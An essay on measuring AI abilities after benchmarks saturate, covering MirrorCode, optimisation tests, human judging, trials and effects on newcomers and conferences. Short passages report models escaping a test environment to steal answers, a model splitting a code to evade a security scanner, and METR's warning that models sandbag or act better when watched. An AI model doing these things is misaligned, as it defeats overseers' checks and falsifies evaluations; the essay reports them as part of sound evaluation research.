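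Dropping the text-only rule takes the least time and money. Models reason less well about pictures and space than about text, and Burnham thinks one person can still build a useful visual test, like his team's test with IKEA furniture, in a week. Designers who drop the requirement that human experts outperform models can set tasks that nobody has managed yet, as FrontierMath: Open Problems does. Longer tasks and work that is hard to grade take more time and money.

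Making a task longer doesn't always make a test stay informative for longer. Some older tests filled a model's working memory with data and required it to keep track of many things at once. On one of them, GraphWalks, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored under 40%. Burnham expects more from long tasks that need planning, such as playing a card game repeatedly, which Epoch AI later tried with EBR-bench.

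Designers could also collect simple questions that models get wrong for odd reasons. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one school mathematics problem, and some models advised people to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. Such questions are getting harder to find. They can disprove the claim that AI never makes silly mistakes, but Burnham doubts that these mistakes matter much in practice, because a model would probably notice them during a longer task.

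### Adjustable difficulty

A test could stay informative for longer if its designers could make the tasks harder without inventing a new kind of task. This is the idea behind MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test that Tom Adamczewski developed with colleagues at Epoch AI and METR. Its easiest targets are tiny utilities, but the same format could in principle extend to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

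Epoch AI gives the model the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but cannot read. The model then writes its own version, which has to produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of automated tests. On average, the model never sees 34% of the tests, so a program that only stored the answers to the visible ones would fail.

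The model has no internet access, and Epoch AI grades its code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. These precautions are reasonable. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 466* how two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and took the solutions to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, from a database belonging to the company Hugging Face.

The 16,000-line text-formatting program that AI could rebuild by May was an implementation of CommonMark. CommonMark is a precise set of rules for turning Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into web pages. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski said his guess that a human engineer would need several weeks was extremely speculative.

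When the benchmark was released in June, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* gives gotree as an example of what Opus 4.7 could do. Biologists use gotree to work with evolutionary trees, and it has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an unaided engineer would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Strictly speaking, it failed, because even the best AI versions of gotree passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The remaining test was for a rarely used command that edits dates.

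The same strictness may explain a disagreement about the largest programs. The Decoder reported that no model solved any of them, while Clark quotes a statement in the MirrorCode paper that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both can be right if the rebuilt pkl was nearly perfect, as the rebuilt gotree was. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. The models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

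The best runs solved 68% of the programs under a 100% rule and 84% under a 99% rule. The stricter rule makes the benchmark last longer, partly by counting small flaws as failures. Line counts can also be misleading. One target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a table, but Clark lists it at 87,000 lines.

Epoch AI has already used the design's main advantage by dropping the small programs from its public ranking. Each model now has to rebuild 15 medium and large programs in two programming languages, with three attempts per program in each language. The 90 attempts would cost about $23,000 if each cost as much as gotree. Each attempt is limited to ten billion tokens and seven days. The time limit would have stopped one earlier run, which lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Scores under the new rules aren't comparable with those from June, so a forecaster needs results for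 older models under the new rules to see a trend.

There will always be larger programs to rebuild, so MirrorCode could keep providing upper bounds, but only for a given budget. In May, Adamczewski's best guess was that more tokens would let models rebuild every program up to about 100,000 lines. Similarly, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had AI write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and nobody knows how far it would have got with a larger budget. Adamczewski thinks Carlini stopped because new improvements had started to introduce bugs, or perhaps because he didn't want to spend more than $20,000.

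Contamination is another problem, since the original programs were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for their successes, but it may have helped.

Developers can also train models on this format. *ProgramGym* (2026) presents environments for training agents to reproduce programs. *ProgramBench* (2026) is a similar test, with targets ranging from a small tool for extracting content from web pages to the interpreter for the programming language PHP. A model that has practised on thousands of such tasks may become much better at copying programs than at other software work. Most programmers have no finished program to copy, and a large part of their job is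 working out what the software should do.

### Scores without a ceiling

An optimisation benchmark scores a model on the best result it can find, so a better model can still score higher even after models have overtaken the best people. Burnham gives three examples. PostTrainBench tests how well AI can improve other AI models through further training, ALE-bench tests how well it can write programs that solve problems with many constraints, and AlgoTune tests how much it can speed up numerical software. The best result on PostTrainBench was 51.1% in May, and Burnham sees no reason for scores to stop there.

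These scores can still have an unknown ceiling. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and no method could finish in less than ten, so the largest possible speed-up is tenfold. If one model reaches 9.6 and another 9.8, they look almost equal, and even a far better model could hardly improve on them. A forecaster who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether AI has stopped improving or the task has little room left for improvement.

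A low score is also hard to interpret. If a model makes a program only twice as fast, it may have missed a better method, or no better method may exist. A human expert's result helps because it proves at least that much is possible. Optimisation tests therefore give an upper bound on a model's ability only where someone else has already done better.

Their other advantage is that a good answer can be useful in itself. Adamczewski suggests asking AI to speed up the compiler for Rust, a programming language whose users often complain about slow compilation. Engineers have already worked hard on such widely used software, so a large gain would be hard to dismiss as an easy win. Clark reports a result of this kind from the NanoGPT challenge, a contest to train a small language model efficiently. An unreleased OpenAI model made a significant improvement by finding a new way to lower the learning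 rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step.

### Questions that change

Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. In projects such as Dynabench (2021), people look for questions that the current model gets wrong. Researchers add these to the data and train a new model, then repeat the search with that model. In theory, the test gets harder as the models get better.

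According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt's group proved mathematically that progress under this process can stall after a few rounds. For example, each new model might correct the latest mistakes but start making some of the old ones again, so people would keep finding errors while the models got no better overall.

The proof shows that progress can stall, but not that it always will. It also concerns a cycle in which researchers train models on the questions they collect, so it has less bearing on tests such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, whose designers regularly add new questions mainly to limit contamination.

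Fresh questions reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but a test that uses them may still fail to distinguish the best models. On LiveBench, the best models were nearly tied despite regular updates to the questions.

Changing the questions also makes it harder to measure progress over time. If one model scores 60% in January and another scores 60% on a new set in June, the second model may be much better, or the June questions may be easier. To find out, someone has to run the January model on the June questions or keep some old questions in the new set.

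*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that constantly updated tests also cost much more than the alternatives, and that checking new questions takes long enough to make keeping up with the models difficult. Few fields have a natural supply of new material like the recent software flaws that OpenAI used in its new version of ExploitBench.

### Human judges and existing institutions

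Human grading used to be too expensive for benchmarks with thousands of short questions, but it is more affordable for a few long tasks. An expert who charges $150 an hour and spends eight hours grading the result of a $2,600 run adds $1,200, less than half the cost of the run. If an answer to an exam question costs a few cents to generate, even five minutes of the expert's time would cost hundreds of times as much.

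The hard part of human grading is getting judges to apply a consistent standard. Burnham recommends using institutions that already do this. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, two judges mark each solution. They start with detailed guidelines, revise them when students find unexpected approaches, and argue over disputed marks. In 2025 Google submitted its AI's solutions anonymously, and the judges graded them the same way. Burnham considers this one of the best examples of human-graded testing, although few people thought of it as a benchmark at the time.

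The Olympiad soon stopped being hard for AI systems, several of which got perfect scores in 2026. Experienced judges made the results trustworthy, but the test can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score.

Contests with no maximum score might stay informative for longer. Burnham suggests entering AI-written stories in short-story competitions and AI-written papers at scientific conferences, where the goal would be to win the best paper award. Adamczewski thinks reviewers might agree to spend 5 or 10% of their time on such papers, perhaps if AI companies paid them well. Some fields are already short of reviewers, so the money could help, but many AI submissions would make the shortage worse. The organisers would also have to count every entry, because otherwise a company could submit a hundred papers and announce only the one that won.

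CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, tests AI in real settings where nobody can define success exactly or check it automatically, and collects earlier experiments of this kind. These experiments reveal problems that a tidy benchmark would leave out, but they are hard to compare because each has its own task and judges. Hong's tests, which use Epoch AI's own office work, are easier to compare over time because the same organisation repeats them with new models.

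Repeating a test can be worthwhile even while every model fails. Burnham thinks AI makes a large jump roughly every 18 months, and suggests holding a contest about every four months on something AI obviously can't do yet. By the time a jump comes, the organisers will have a reliable method and a series of failures to compare the new results with.

AI judges would be cheaper than people, and they work best with very specific instructions. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from corporate law, consulting and investment banking, gives an AI judge a detailed checklist. One item might be whether a report correctly states that a data breach violated a particular clause of a contract. Burnham finds it plausible that AI can judge such specific items but is sceptical about using it to judge vaguer qualities. Adamczewski is more interested in finding out how AI can judge those qualities well.

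### Reading the solutions to easy questions

A saturated benchmark still has some use if AI judges can read the working of two models that both got full marks and tell which would do better on a harder test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether they can.

The researchers used old results to imitate the problem:

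1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Seven or eight models from one half-year served as references, and the task was to predict the ability of eight models from the next.
2. They called an item easy if the three best reference models all answered it correctly.
3. They measured each model's actual ability on the remaining, harder items, using item response theory.
4. They gave an AI judge only correct solutions to the easy items. The judge compared solutions in pairs, and the researchers used the known abilities of the reference models to turn its verdicts into predictions.

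Because every solution was correct, the judge could rely only on how the models had worked. The researchers compared its predictions with a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. These are the average squared errors for the 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026:

| Field | Baseline | AI judge comparing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
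| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The squared error fell 5.3-fold overall, but the typical miss fell only 2.3-fold, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat because it didn't account for new models usually being better than old ones. A forecaster who simply extended the trend might have beaten it too. The judge's advantage was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity.

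Other ways of using the solutions worked less well. Predictions from simple features such as length and writing style had an error of 0.86. When the judge scored one solution at a time instead of comparing two, the error was 1.01. Neither method was significantly better than the baseline overall.

Much of the useful information was in the models' private reasoning. Without it, the judge's error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. This is a problem for outside testers, because companies usually hide this reasoning. Even without the reasoning, the judge beat the baseline in programming on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

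The method failed badly on reasoning models. In mathematics, the researchers used models from late 2024 as references and predicted the abilities of eight models from early 2025. The average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge underestimated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, so the length of the solutions can't fully explain it.

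Reading old solutions therefore takes few resources and is useful for comparing models that work in similar ways, but it is a poor way to set an upper bound. The judge's predictions for the first reasoning models were far too low, and forecasters and safety teams most need a warning when a new kind of model appears.

### Trials, surveys and outside assessors

Some evidence about AI comes from controlled trials instead of benchmarks. Researchers compare people who may use AI with people who may not, or randomly choose which tasks a person may use it for. In METR's trials, AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source software developers, while newer models seem to speed them up considerably. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

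One reason is that some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and doesn't affect the rest, it makes the developer 50% faster overall. But if the developer keeps three of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured gain is only about 24%.

The other reason is that developers now run several AI agents at once. If three agents each take two hours on a task that would take the developer two hours by hand, the time per task hasn't changed, but the developer finishes three tasks instead of one. METR is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of the agents' transcripts.

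A trial can also go out of date because AI becomes able to do the tasks without people. Clark describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, people who used Claude were about twice as effective as those who didn't, and took 181 minutes to complete the tasks. Claude couldn't do any of the tasks alone. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one without help in less than ten minutes. By then, measuring how much AI helps people would have given a poor picture of what it could do.

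Surveys of AI companies' staff are quick and cheap, and they can cover a whole job, including the vague parts that benchmarks leave out. But all the participants in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, and this may have biased their answers. Asking the same question every few months would be more informative, because a steady bias affects the trend in the answers less than their level.

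Outside assessors who work inside a company can observe unreleased models doing real work over long periods. OpenAI's experience suggests this would reveal problems that tests miss. According to Clark, the company found unwanted behaviour during internal use that its evaluations had not detected. In one case, a model split a password-like code in two to get it past a security scanner. An independent assessor could report such cases without sharing the company's interest in playing them down. But the company still controls what the assessor sees, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

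### Cost, speed and upper bounds

The differences between these methods matter more for some purposes than others. A forecaster mostly needs regular results that can be compared over time, while a safety team may need an upper bound before a release.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Objectivity | Upper bound? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable difficulty, as in MirrorCode | High for each model | About a week | High | Yes, for exactly specified programs and a stated budget |
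| Optimisation tasks | Mostly computing | Fast to grade | High | Only where someone has done better |
| Changing questions | High, and never ends | Slow to prepare | High if answers are exact | Until models catch up |
| Human judges | High | Weeks, or once a year for contests | Depends on the judges | Yes, if the task is hard enough |
| Reading old solutions | Low | Fast | Moderate | No |
| Controlled trials | High | Months | High if people follow the rules | Weak |
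| Staff surveys | Low | Days | Low | Weak |
| Outside assessors | High | Continuous | Depends on their independence | Possibly, with enough access |

MirrorCode and human-judged tasks look best for setting upper bounds, but a safety team would still need a hard test for each danger. Human judges may be the only option when no program can grade the test.

All these upper bounds also depend on the model trying its best. METR warns that AI systems usually know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, and that capable models may hold back on tests of ability. A model that deliberately left bugs in its programs would get a low score on MirrorCode, and more time or tokens wouldn't raise it. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. If those monitors miss a model that is holding back, even a well-designed hard test will make it look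 safer than it is.

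## How shared tools affect newcomers

The number of people who can work on a hard problem, or build a test for one, depends partly on how many of the tools they have to build themselves. In 2023 METR wrote its own software, Vivaria, for running AI agents on test tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a student starting today can download the same software.

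Newcomers lack different things. New researchers, such as doctoral students and people moving in from other fields, have to learn the subject and then persuade someone to hire them. Small groups have the skills but little staff or money. Amateurs don't need a job in the field, but they need experts to tell them whether they have found anything. A tool that helps an amateur get a result can also keep a student from learning to do the work without it.

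### Four layers of tools

| Layer | Examples | What a newcomer is spared | What is left to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common data and scoring | Bloom's Erdős problems website, ImageNet | Collecting problems and agreeing on what counts as success | Choosing a problem worth the effort |
| Code libraries and downloadable models | Mathlib, the models on Hugging Face | Writing standard code or training a model from scratch | Adapting them and paying for hardware |
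| Evaluation frameworks | Inspect | Connecting models to tasks, isolating their code and logging the results | Writing good tasks and paying for the runs |
| AI assistants | ChatGPT, Claude | Writing the code or the proof | Judging whether the result is right, new and important |

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures, drew on all four layers and has only two authors. Adamczewski and Bloom took the formal statements of 50 of the conjectures from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. They translated the other 18 with an automated pipeline, and Bloom checked each one. The statements rely on definitions from Mathlib, and the agent that attempts the proofs uses a ready-made component of Inspect.

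That component lets a model delegate work to copies of itself and keep a to-do list. A newcomer may not need it. OEIS Open, another benchmark of open conjectures, compared it with a basic agent and found no difference in accuracy. The setup mattered a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, though, so whether a newcomer needs the component probably depends on the kind of task.

Shared frameworks can also affect scores. METR ran five models on its original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. OpenAI's o3 had a measured time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Those differences are well within the margins of error, but two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, had significantly higher average scores in Vivaria. On the revised tasks, the two systems gave almost the same horizons. METR could make this comparison only because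 it had its own system. If everyone used Inspect, a quirk in it could affect everyone's results and be hard to notice.

### Frictionless reproducibility

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes the broadest case that shared tools speed up research. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues that machine learning advanced so quickly because it combined three practices:

1. Researchers share their data.
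2. They share their code in a form that others can run again exactly.
3. They compete on challenges with a public dataset, a fixed measure of success and a public ranking.

The third practice is the common task method, which DARPA made a norm in the 1980s. In Donoho's account, all three have only recently become "frictionless". A researcher can get the data, code and scores immediately, without asking permission, often with a single line of code. Someone who hears about an experiment at another university can rerun it within minutes, change one part and publish the new version for others to build on.

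Donoho's evidence is that fields with only two of the practices seem to move more slowly. Entrants in the Netflix contest had common data and a common score but generally did not share code. Medical researchers often can't share patient data, so outsiders can read about a method but can't test it. Much of computational science shares data and code but has no score to compete on. Donoho concludes that the practices matter more than deep learning, and that other methods would have improved similarly if companies had invested as much in them.

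Donoho's account explains well why machine learning is easy to enter, but it explains the field's progress less well, because the fields he compares differ in many other ways. He estimates that the world's computing budget grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, and machine learning benefits from computing power more than most subjects do. *Data Science at the Singularity* appeared with 16 published discussions, which *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists. Lorena Barba titled hers "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana Freire asked whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

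Research that uses the best AI models has become harder to reproduce, although Donoho expected the remaining friction in reproducing research to vanish soon. METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available. Several of the most important mathematical results of 2026 came from models that their developers have not released. People outside those companies can check the proofs but cannot rerun the process that found them.

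### Kevin Barreto and Liam Price

The best-known success by newcomers using these tools came in March 2026, with the first solution to a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes Price as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics and Barreto as a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Late in 2025 they started giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's website. An AI researcher then gave each a ChatGPT Pro subscription to encourage them.

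The problem Barreto and Price solved in March was to find a way to build large hypergraphs (collections of overlapping groups of points) that avoid a certain pattern. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Will Brian, who contributed the problem, estimated that five to ten people had seriously tried to solve it and that an expert would need one to three months. Brian confirmed the solution and said he had wondered whether the AI's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. He planned to write up the solution, and the two could join him as coauthors.

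Barreto and Price's contribution was choosing the problem, running the model and getting the answer to someone who could judge it. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a project to formalise the mathematics, lists them as "prompters", which seems accurate. One reader of the announcement suspected that they had done more, and compared the model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Later tests make that unlikely. In Epoch AI's automated setup, with no help from Barreto or Price, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in one of four.

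The same tests suggest that someone else would soon have found the solution, and a third user, Geby Jaff, got one shortly afterwards. However, Epoch AI's own earlier run of GPT-5.4 Pro on the open problems had solved none of them, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If the hypergraph problem was in that run, the extra attempts by outsiders made a difference.

In April, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. He used a single prompt and knew nothing of the problem's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* says the model found a solution in about 80 minutes. Barreto saw that the solution was unusual and told experts, including Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had got stuck trying to prove the same conjecture. Lichtman told Scientific American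 that the raw proof was poor and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao then shortened it.

Price needed no training to get the proof, but he needed Barreto, and both needed Lichtman and Tao. Barreto is also no longer an amateur. According to The Decoder, he said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team.

Nobody knows how typical they are, because newspapers don't write about people who spend their evenings giving open problems to ChatGPT and solve none. There may be thousands of such people.

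### What a fair test costs

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large companies and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their share of the papers at major AI conferences, while the share from middle- and lower-ranked universities fell. They attributed the change largely to unequal access to computing power.

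FrontierMath Erdős gives a recent price for taking part. Its code is free, but each of its 68 conjectures has a budget of $300, so testing one AI system costs up to

68 × $300 = $20,400

Repeating the original comparison of five systems would cost up to $102,000, and mistakes can add to the expense. Epoch AI used the wrong prices for GPT-6 Astra, so attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the run cost about $37,000 instead of the $20,000 it should have cost.

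A small group could save money by testing Astra on ten conjectures for at most $3,000. But if the model solves 3% of such conjectures, there is a 74% chance it will solve none of the ten, and the group would learn very little. Measuring a success rate that low requires paying for many attempts, most of which will fail.

Amateurs can pick any problem, stop whenever they like and publish only what works, because they aren't trying to measure anything. Astra's cheapest solution to any of the 68 conjectures cost $47. Shared tools have lowered the cost of a single lucky success much more than the cost of a reliable measurement, so newcomers are more likely to add another impressive result than to help anyone interpret such results.

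Low-cost research on AI models themselves is still possible in some settings, as Frieder's entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest showed. That contest limited every entrant's hardware, but few others do.

### Crowding around the same problems

Researchers who start from the same materials may end up working on the same questions. Bernard Koch and colleagues examined this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using records of which papers used which datasets between 2015 and 2020. They found that research on most tasks became concentrated on fewer datasets over time. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded uses.

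AI mathematics in 2026 seems to rely on shared sources in a similar way. Barreto and Price, OpenAI's unit distance result, FrontierMath Erdős and the proof-searching agent that settled nine statements all used problems posed by Paul Erdős, and most of this work relied on a single website. One alternative, OEIS Open, has 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. A progress chart based on Erdős problems mostly measures progress in number theory and combinatorics, the study of arrangements and networks.

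The tools can also influence which methods succeed. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical on a large scale only when people started running them on graphics chips developed for video games.

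Donoho makes a related claim about the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. He cites later work suggesting that a simpler design that needed much less computation could have done as well. But nobody entered one, so researchers and companies spent the next decade improving the winner's approach. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened if a different design had won.

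Mathlib now has a similar influence in mathematics. FrontierMath Erdős can include a conjecture only if Mathlib's definitions, or short additions to them, are enough to state it. Proofs that rely on theorems missing from Mathlib also take much more code, as OpenAI's unit distance proof did. AI will therefore look better at the branches of mathematics that Mathlib already covers, and a newcomer who wants a computer-checked result has a reason to choose one of those branches.

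### What novices learn when AI helps them

Programming students have been the subjects of most of the relevant experiments. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote code with ChatGPT and 26 without it:

| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Time on the third task | 5.9 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
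| Recalled a line of their code accurately, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Could not recall any line, straight afterwards | 24% | 4% |
| Could not recall any line, at a later test | 41% | 4% |

The students with ChatGPT produced better work in less time and remembered less of it. But memory for a line of code is a rough measure of learning. Good programmers often forget exact lines, and people who spend half as long on something will usually remember less of it.

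Fixing a bug is a better test of understanding. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched off the AI in a programming editor and asked novices to find and fix a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program run. Of the 26 novices who had worked without AI, 18 succeeded, compared with only six of the 26 who had used AI without supervision. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Losing a familiar tool may explain part of it, but most of it probably reflects what the novices had learned.

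The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records had stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school students. The paper's explanation is that some people use AI to extend their practice and others to avoid it, and that qualifying contests without AI select the first group. That fits the data, but some users may also have turned to AI because they were already improving slowly.

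The design of an AI assistant seems to affect how much people learn with it. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 people were split between three versions of AI help: an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher that was not allowed to give complete solutions, and AI Cosmos, which had the same restriction but added a workbench for running and debugging code. AI Cosmos produced the largest learning gains, both for people who knew little at the start and for those who knew more. The tool's makers ran the trial, and each group had fewer than 20 people, so someone else needs to replicate the result.

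*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that the structure of the teaching determines whether AI builds skill. It cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming courses, about two thirds of which reported shallow learning from over-reliance. It also describes struggling novices who finish a task with AI and believe they did better than they did. Amateurs working alone may not discover this because they have no teacher to point it out.

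These experiments mostly measured people's skill without AI. That skill may matter less each year for routine code, because AI will be available to help. This is less true of research, where someone still has to notice when a proof or experiment is wrong, and the bug-fixing result suggests that unsupervised AI use weakens that ability in particular.

### The effect on the people who check

Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mentorship, Interrupted* that the main burden falls on mentors. They studied Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with experienced open-source programmers since 2005. They read every relevant discussion on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

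Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and by small first contributions to a project. Now that applicants can use AI for both, neither is good evidence of skill. One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's words "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant with a sound proposal, then discovered that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for managing changes to code. When a third asked contributors why they had made a change, they sent an AI-generated answer.

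The mentors responded by checking more, including through interviews, which left less time for teaching. They reported fatigue, and one organisation left the programme because the work became too much. AI also helped in some ways, such as introducing people to a project and doing a first pass of code review. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, and three of the researchers work for Google, which runs the programme.

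The damage could last, because some former participants return as mentors. If newcomers finish without learning much, or mentors give up, the programme will have fewer people who can train the next group.

### Conferences and hiring committees

Theoretical computer scientists have had to respond quickly to a sharp rise in paper submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) received about 800 for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, but at the beginning of November 2026 it listed 1,665 for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled in a year at the machine learning conference ICLR, from 20,000 to 60,000.

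The STOC committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, each member would have to write about 50 reviews for 1,665 papers, compared with 24 for 800 papers, unless outside reviewers do some of them. The final number of papers may be lower, because under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* a paper counts as withdrawn if its authors did not upload a video by 16 November.

The committee mainly worries that people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive use. The new rules also limit each person to five submissions and make papers public with their authors' names on them. An author must also appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes to explain the work.

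Most of these rules should hinder a careless author more than a serious newcomer, but some could hurt newcomers. The Computational Complexity blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) suggests that the five-paper limit may hurt students whose supervisors write many papers, and that reviewers may mark down non-native English speakers because of their videos. The worry about language is justified because, although STOC says reviewers mainly evaluate the paper, its video instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

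The same problem arises in hiring, where the stakes are higher. Daniel Lemire, a software researcher, claims that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce work equivalent to a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within a few weeks (Lemire, 2026, *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*). This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, employers can no longer learn much about a candidate from a thesis or a list of papers.

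In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes and broadly supports two changes proposed by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain a result at a blackboard.

The limit helps candidates who can't afford the best models, because producing 20 papers with AI would no longer be an advantage. Fortnow asks whether, without it, departments are rewarding access to expensive AI. But the cut-off date favours established researchers over newcomers. Someone who began research in 2020 can offer six years of earlier work as well as three recent papers, while someone who began in August 2026 can offer only the three. That may be reasonable, because the earlier work is better evidence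 of unaided skill.

Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge people on a few papers, as did every hiring committee on which Huiberts has served. As an applicant, Huiberts saw this format less often, in only one or two of the jobs applied for.

Rules that test newcomers' understanding look more promising than bans on AI. Xing and colleagues found that mentors could rarely prove that AI had written a piece of code, so bans added to their work and achieved little. When a project required newcomers to understand what they submitted, mentors could check by asking for an explanation, which is also a way of teaching. STOC's videos and the blackboard talks use the same idea. These checks still take up experts' time, which the flood of submissions has made scarce.

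### Faster progress or faster saturation

Submissions to STOC doubled, but forecasters can't tell from this whether twice as many authors submitted papers or the same authors each submitted twice as many.

Suppose 100 people a month each try one unsolved math problem with AI, and each has a 3% chance of success. They will solve about three problems a month. If 1,000 people try, they will solve about 30, even though neither the people nor the models have improved. The extra solutions are real progress in mathematics, but a forecaster who counted only solved problems would wrongly conclude that AI had become much more capable.

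On a benchmark with known answers, extra entrants can raise the record without any real improvement. Suppose a test has 400 items and every team's system is truly 80% accurate. Chance moves each score by about two points either way. The best of ten teams will score about 83% on average, and the best of 1,000 will score between 86% and 87%. Many teams start from the same downloadable model and make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect, but teams can also increase it by tuning their systems to the test over many attempts.

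Testing models with a fixed number of attempts removes the effect of more people trying a problem. Epoch AI did this for the hypergraph problem. The three newer models solved it in five of a total of 12 attempts, while three older ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, failed in all 12 of theirs. Barreto and Price had been trying open problems since late 2025, so better models were probably the main reason this one was solved in March.

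Four kinds of data would help separate real progress from benchmarks merely being used up:

- **Attempts on open problems**, including failures and the money spent on each. Bloom's website would be a natural place to collect them.
- **Scores on new or secret items** for systems built by new entrants. If their public scores rise and these don't, the entrants are only using up the test.
- **First-time authors**, and how often other researchers build on their results. STOC's public list makes the authors easy to count for 2027, but there is no comparable public list of submissions for earlier years.
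- **Newcomers' skill without AI** after several years, since people who can't recognise a wrong result will add to the checking that experts have to do.

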